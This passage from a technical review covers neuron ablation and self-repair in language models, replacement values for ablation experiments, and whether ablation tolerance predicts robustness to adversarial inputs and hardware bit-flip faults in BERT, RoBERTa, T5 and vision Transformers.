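To see how another component responds, Ahmad and colleagues hold the first neuron at a given dose and then swap the second component's activation for its value on the partner statement. They define its contribution $E$ as the amount by which this swap lowers the lead of the correct answer, measured in logits. A positive $E$ means that the component supports the answer, and a negative $E$ that it opposes it. They find that the contribution follows a straight line:

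$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *own* is the part that does not depend on the first neuron, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the connection, which is negative for a counterweight. The clearest example in Llama is neuron 8972 in layer 23, which suppresses words such as "lie" and "lying". Its fitted values are −0.015 for *own* and −0.032 for $\gamma$:

| Dose to neuron 11065 | Fitted contribution of neuron 8972 |
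|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.047 |
| +½ | −0.031 |
| 0 (midpoint) | −0.015 |
| −½ | +0.001 |
| −1 (partner's value) | +0.017 |

Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to the neuron's contribution at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contribution at +½ and −½. These measurements missed the line by at most 1.4% of the range of the data, with no sudden change at the intermediate doses. A single test at −1 would show only that the neuron had switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it, which would look like a backup compensating for the change.

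This pair illustrates compensation clearly, but the effect is tiny. Giving neuron 11065 its partner's value lowers the model's lead, summed over the true and false statements, from 7.78 to 3.67. Over the same range, neuron 8972's contribution rises by about 0.13, or 3% of that loss. Compensation is much stronger in Gemma-2-9B. When the two neurons that carry its answer receive their partners' values, compensation restores 17% of the lost lead on true statements and 25% on false ones.

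#### How far the evidence goes

Across the four models, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other directions that could receive the altered signal. For 68 of them, the slope differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They selected only components whose output promotes or suppresses words about truth, so this proportion doesn't describe the models as a whole. Connections also tended to be stronger when the first neuron's output weights were aligned with the second component's input weights, which supports the idea that the connections exist before any ablation.

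The straight line is limited evidence that the response is linear, because almost any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range, and most of these responses level off beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test can't exclude other smooth curves. The result is still evidence against a backup that stays inactive until the signal disappears, at least for the components they tested.

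Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes further than their evidence. They studied one true-or-false task at one word position, plus the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law. Normalization may also be a separate cause. It explained at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest counterweights when they swapped in values from a partner statement. They accept that this check does not cover deleting a large component, after which normalization can enlarge everything that remains.

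### Compensation in encoder classifiers

All of this evidence on counterweights comes from decoder language models. The closest results from the encoder classifiers described earlier are for MambaVision, where damaging some pairs of blocks together reduced accuracy more than damaging the blocks separately. In those pairs, one block matters more once the other is missing, which is the kind of change that Ahmad and colleagues measure. But the experiments tested each pair at only one level of damage and measured only accuracy, so they can't show whether the response was gradual or sudden, or whether the correct class simply lost its lead over the others. The results for BERT's two outlier coordinates on film reviews leave the same uncertainty.

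The method does not require a decoder. For a sentiment classifier, the pairs could be reviews that differ in one word, such as "superb" and "dull", and the lead would be the gap between the two logits. The experimenter would set one important neuron to five doses between +1 and −1 and measure how much later neurons contribute at each dose. A backup would contribute nothing until the signal was nearly gone. A duplicate would support the right answer at every dose, and a counterweight would oppose it in the intact model.

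BERT normalizes after every block, so testing it would also require recording the variance at each LayerNorm to show how much of a later neuron's response is only rescaling.

### Choosing a replacement value

The right replacement depends on what the experiment is meant to measure:

| Replacement | What it is suited to measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Damage from a neuron that is deleted or stuck at zero | Mistakes a needed constant for information |
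| Mean | The use of information that varies between inputs, at little cost | The average may be a value the neuron never takes |
| Peak | The same, for neurons with a clear resting value | The most common value may belong to one class |
| Resample | Reliance on the neuron matching the current input | Adds misleading evidence, and needs many draws |
| Value from a matched input | Whether the neuron can carry a particular difference, such as positive against negative | Overstates the loss from missing information |
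| Optimal constant | The smallest loss possible without the neuron's information | Becomes a form of retraining when it covers many neurons |
| Several doses | How other components respond as the signal fades | Needs paired inputs and a neuron that separates them |

Using two replacements on the same neurons can settle what one leaves open, as zero and mean ablation together did for LLaMA2's massive activations.

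## Whether internal damage predicts failures on attacked inputs and faulty hardware

The property that lets a classifier keep its accuracy after losing many neurons can also expose it to an attack. Suppose two classifiers have 100 neurons each and answer "positive" when the gap between their logits (positive minus negative) is above zero. On a positive review, each neuron in the *spread* classifier adds 0.1 to the gap, while in the *concentrated* classifier one neuron adds 10 and the rest add nothing. All the output weights in use are 1.

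| Change to the neurons | Gap, spread | Gap, concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 90 random neurons set to zero | 1 | 0 in nine draws out of ten |
| Independent noise of 0.11 on every neuron | 10 ± 1.1 | 10 ± 0.11 |
| Every neuron moved by 0.11 against the answer | **−1** | 9.89 |

The spread classifier still answers correctly after losing 90% of its neurons but gives the wrong answer after a small coordinated shift. Gradient-based attacks search for inputs that cause such shifts. SYNAPSE's BERT malware detector may be a real example, since it tolerated heavy silencing but not a weak attack on its input.

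### Skill neurons and adversarial text

In 2023, Ackermann and Ohmer compared the two kinds of robustness in RoBERTa-base and T5-base, a Transformer with both an encoder and a decoder. For each task they used five prompts of 100 learned vectors, one taken from earlier work and four that they trained themselves, and ranked the feed-forward neurons by how well each predicts the label. For adversarial inputs they used AdvGLUE, a version of GLUE altered in 14 ways, including typos, synonyms and distracting sentences. These are the accuracies:

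| Task | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, clean | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 87.1% | 37.2% | 88.7% | 59.2% |
| QNLI | 90.4% | 45.1% | 92.4% | 60.1% |
| SST-2 | 98.7% | 45.3% | 94.0% | 45.4% |

(RoBERTa's 98.7% on SST-2 may be a misprint, since the original skill-neuron study measured 91.8% for the same model.)

Ackermann and Ohmer describe T5 as slightly more robust because it stays above chance on two of the three tasks. But 59% of the adversarial QQP examples have the same label, so a model that always gave that label would do as well as T5. QNLI is therefore the only task where T5 clearly beats a constant answer.

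In both models, setting the most predictive 1% to 15% of neurons to zero lowered accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, and RoBERTa lost more accuracy than T5. T5 therefore tolerated ablation better and also did better on adversarial text, as expected if one kind of robustness predicts the other.

Two models are very little evidence for such a link, and both the attack and ablation results have other possible explanations. AdvGLUE contains attacks developed against models based on BERT and RoBERTa, which puts RoBERTa at a disadvantage. The ablation test left T5's decoder intact, and the decoder may contain skill neurons of its own. T5's activations are also sparse, so many randomly chosen neurons were already at zero and ablating them changed nothing.

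#### Whether the same neurons stay predictive

A more informative test is whether neurons that predict the label on clean text still predict it on adversarial text. The rank correlation between neurons' predictivity on the two kinds of text was 0.57 to 0.84 in T5, depending on the task, and −0.01 to 0.07 in RoBERTa. T5's inactive neurons inflate its correlations because they rank low on both kinds of text, but a large difference between the models remained after Ackermann and Ohmer standardised the scores.

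The ablation results matched the correlations. In T5, zeroing the neurons selected on clean QQP or QNLI lowered accuracy on the adversarial version more than zeroing random neurons did, and zeroing those selected on the adversarial version likewise lowered clean accuracy more. In RoBERTa, zeroing the selected neurons did no more damage than zeroing random ones, and sometimes less. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that attacks may work by altering the activations of skill neurons, and that a robust model keeps activating the right ones.

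RoBERTa's results are weak evidence for that argument. Its accuracy on these tasks was already below 50%, so removing a neuron that supports its answers could raise accuracy as easily as lower it. The near-zero correlations could also come from how Ackermann and Ohmer measured predictivity. They compared each activation on adversarial text with the neuron's average on clean text. Suppose that average is 0.5, and on adversarial text the neuron's activation is around 0.9 for one label and 0.7 for the other. The neuron still separates the labels, but its activation is always above 0.5, so its predictivity falls to the share of the more common label. Recomputing the averages on adversarial text would show how many of RoBERTa's skill neurons had only shifted in this way.

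### Correcting neurons while the model runs

If a model's weakness were in particular neurons, correcting them should make it resist attacks without retraining. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, tried this on convolutional image networks that had already had training against attacks. Their defence has three steps:

1. For each class, rank the neurons in the layer before the output by how much zeroing each one lowers that class's logit. (A cheaper version ranks them with the help of CLIP.)
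2. Run the image through the network with some added noise to get a provisional class.
3. Run the image again, keeping only the 50 neurons most important to that class.

In a network with 640 neurons in that layer, the last step removes 92% of them. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all nine attacks that Kulkarni and Weng tried.

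| Defence | No attack | AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | Worst case of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Noise only | 84.93% | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| Random 50 neurons kept, with noise | 85.33% | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| Top 50 neurons kept, without noise | 85.33% | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Top 50 neurons kept, with noise | 85.17% | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Six of the nine attacks target the defence's main weakness by finding an image that fools the undefended network. The first run then gives the wrong provisional class, and the second run keeps that class's neurons. The gain disappears without noise and shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.8 with it. On ImageNet, the gains for two ResNet-50 models shrink from almost 3 points to about 0.9.

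The random control shows that the choice of neurons matters for this small gain. It also shows that this network's tolerance of neuron removal did not predict its robustness to altered images. Removing 92% of a layer at random had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy, yet small changes to the image still lowered accuracy by 29 points.

Kulkarni and Weng also measured how successful attacks change neuron activity in five networks. On average, the true class's important neurons became 33% less active and the wrong class's became 33% more active, while unimportant neurons barely changed. This does not show that the weakness lies in those neurons, because they feed directly into the output layer. Any attack that changes the answer has to shift activity from one class's neurons to the other's, even if the error began many layers earlier.

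#### Damping neurons in vision Transformers

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) looked for the weakness in all layers. They scored each neuron by its activation times its gradient, summed over the image patches. They defined *adversarial neurons* as those that rank near the top on an attacked image but not on the original. Their defence, NeuroShield-ViT, multiplies the activations of these neurons by a constant below 0.5. The next table gives accuracies on 100 ImageNet classes. PGD repeats the FGSM step many times, and IGO changes the image until its final [CLS] vector matches that of an unrelated image.

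| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | IGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 84.7% | 62.0% | 10.1% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-S, damped | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% | 62.7% |
| DeiT-B | 79.0% | 68.0% | 24.1% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| DeiT-B, damped | 72.7% | 68.0% | 44.2% | 52.3% | 64.3% |
| ViT-B | 88.0% | 68.0% | 20.2% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B, damped | 85.7% | 72.3% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 71.6% |

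These gains are many times larger than those of Kulkarni and Weng, but Islam and colleagues report no attack designed to get around the defence. On the damped DeiT-B, 100 steps of PGD do less harm than 20, although a longer attack computed on the defended model should do at least as much. This suggests that they computed the attacks on the undamped models, but the eight-point difference could be partly chance, since each test used only 200 images.

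A perturbation tuned to one exact network may stop working after almost any change to that network. In the same study, adding noise to the image, which doesn't require selecting neurons, raised ViT-B's accuracy under IGO from 0% to 45.8%. Results at different damping strengths also fit this explanation. Islam and colleagues varied the share of calibration images used to select neurons from the top 2%, and larger shares presumably selected more neurons. With 5% of the images, setting the selected neurons to zero gave 67% accuracy on attacked images, and halving them gave 45%. With all the images, zeroing gave 28% and halving gave 74%. Large changes to a few neurons therefore worked about as well as small changes to many, as would be expected if the total size of the disturbance matters more than which neurons receive it.

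Damping an equal number of random neurons would test that explanation, but Islam and colleagues report no such control. They mention *gradient masking*, where a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the weakness, as a possible reason for the poor results against FGSM. Because damping multiplies by a constant, an attacker who knows which neurons are damped can compute gradients through it. Running PGD on the damped model would show how much of the gain remains against such an attacker.

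### When a bit flips

Radiation or a voltage problem can flip a stored bit while a classifier is in use, and this can give a neuron a value it never normally takes. An experiment on hardware faults can therefore use such values, although they are a problem when a researcher wants to know what information the neuron carries. To show what happens after a real fault, the experiment has to produce the same values as real faults, in the same places and about as often, and zeroing the top-ranked neurons does none of these things.

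A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit $s$, eight bits for the exponent $E$, and 23 bits for the fraction $m$:

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times (1+m)$$

For a weight of 0.02, $E$ is 121 and $m$ is 0.28. Flipping a single bit gives:

| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Sign (bit 31) | −0.02 |
| Highest exponent bit (bit 30) | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| Second-highest exponent bit (bit 29) | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
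| Third-lowest exponent bit (bit 25) | 0.32 |
| Highest fraction bit (bit 22) | 0.028 |
| Lowest fraction bit (bit 0) | 0.02, changed by 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Flipping bit 29 is almost the same as setting this weight to zero. Most of the other flips are milder, but flipping bit 30 is vastly worse. It is the only flip that can move a weight between −2 and 2 outside that range.

A huge value does its damage partly through LayerNorm. Suppose one of 768 coordinates jumps to a million while the others stay around 1. The standard deviation rises to about 36,000, so after normalization the large coordinate is about 27.7 and the others are close to −0.04. The differences among those 767 coordinates, which carried the information, almost vanish. The fault therefore effectively removes 767 coordinates, instead of the one that zeroing would remove.

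*On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) measured how much the effect of a fault depends on which bit flips in a Transformer that generates video. Performance fell by 46.3% on average when the highest flipped bit was the top exponent bit, and by at most 3.4% on average when it was in any other position.

#### Zeroing as the repair

The clearest evidence that zeroing is a poor model of a bit flip comes from an experiment that uses zeroing to limit the damage from bit flips. In *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*, Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues (2025) flipped random bits in the weights of ViT, DeiT and Swin classifiers and tested them on CIFAR-10. They replaced the least significant bit of each weight with a parity bit, set so that the weight has an even number of ones. When a single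 flip makes that number odd, the system sets the whole weight to zero.

Without this protection, accuracy fell abruptly once a few exponent bits had flipped. With it, the classifiers stayed reliable up to about one flipped bit in 100,000. In Swin-Base, that is roughly 28,000 flips, with almost as many of the model's 88 million weights (0.03%) set to zero.

DeiT-Tiny's accuracy varied about as much at 2 flips per 10 million bits without protection as at 2 flips per 100,000 bits with it. The model has between five and six million weights, so these rates correspond to about 35 uncorrected flips and about 3,500 flips followed by zeroing. The true difference is probably larger, because Baradaran and colleagues never flipped bit 30 in order to avoid infinite values.

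#### Failure rates and where faults do most harm

In many deployed models, each weight is an 8-bit integer, which limits how much a flipped bit can change it. If a layer's weights range from −0.5 to 0.5, one step is about 0.004, and flipping the top bit changes a weight by 128 steps, or 0.5. *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) tested seven vision Transformers in this format on ImageNet, flipping between one bit in 100 million and one in 100, with ten random trials at each setting.

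When the faults were confined to one layer at a time, one 12-layer model lost an average of 5.4 points of accuracy and another lost 4.3, presumably percentage points. Models with 24 layers lost much less, except when the faults were in the first layers. The same study also deleted each layer in turn, and the results followed a similar trend. The first layer and some later ones were the most sensitive in both tests.

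Ablation therefore helps predict hardware failures here, but at the level of layers rather than neurons. This fits what Kousar and Zia found using size-matched nulls, that much of the damage from ablating a block reflects the network's sensitivity at that position. A position that is sensitive to any large change should be sensitive to both missing output and corrupted weights.

The two studies of bit flips reached different conclusions about model size. Baradaran and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, while *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* generally found them more robust. The number format may explain the difference. At the same error rate, a larger model has more flipped bits, and in floating point any of them could produce an extreme value. With 8-bit integers, the errors are bounded, and a larger model may be able to average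 them out. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also used different datasets and training.

A failure rate for single faults needs careful sampling, since the effect of a flip depends on the value it hits. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, flipped one bit at a time in the weights or activations of DeiT models. They counted a failure whenever the top class changed, including changes from a wrong answer to the right one. Before injecting any faults, they had grouped the values that a given bit flip changes by similar amounts, and they used these groups to decide how many flips to test in each. For one layer and one bit, the estimated failure rate is

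$$\hat p = \sum_k W_k\, \hat p_k,$$

where $W_k$ is the share of values in group $k$ and $\hat p_k$ is the failure rate measured there. Suppose flips cause failures in 0.1% of tests on small values, which make up 90% of the total, and in 20% of tests on large ones. The failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%. Testing both groups equally often and ignoring their shares would give 10.05%.

Grouping by value reduced the tests needed for DeiT-Tiny's activations from about 1.66 million to 35,000, for the same target margin of error of ±1 percentage point at 99% confidence. Bires and colleagues note that real faults can flip several bits at once, which they did not test.

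#### Rare failures in redundant models

An average failure rate can hide a small chance of complete collapse. If flips hit all 32 bits of a number equally often, 22 random flips have about an even chance of including at least one top exponent bit, since $1-(31/32)^{22} \approx 0.50$. Flipping that bit can produce an extreme value, and spare neurons offer little protection if a single such value can outweigh the rest.

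Integer weights do not remove the problem entirely. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped 3 in every 10,000 weight bits in an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model, and perplexity reached 6,442 in the worst trial. It also found individual bits that could cause a catastrophic failure when flipped alone.

Some fault tests would miss such failures because they flip only certain bits. *GoldenTransformer* (2025), a toolkit for fault experiments, has separate options for zeroing random activations and flipping bits in weights. It flips only the fraction bits, so one flip can change a weight by at most 50%.

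Zeroing accurately models how some hardware handles errors. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) simulates chips that detect an arithmetic error and discard the last few steps of the calculation, which is exactly equivalent to setting a block of four inputs to zero. But the faults occur in random blocks rather than in the most important neurons, and they are present during training, so the experiment measures how well the models can adapt to faults.

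For an ordinary BERT classifier, the closest match to a real fault is a random bit flip in the running model. In *On the Dependability of Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers (BERT)*, Gao, Su and colleagues injected such errors into different parts and bit positions of BERT, with emotion classification as one of their two tasks. Running the same test on SYNAPSE's emotion classifier and comparing the results with its silencing curve would show directly whether tolerance of silenced neurons predicts tolerance of faulty memory.
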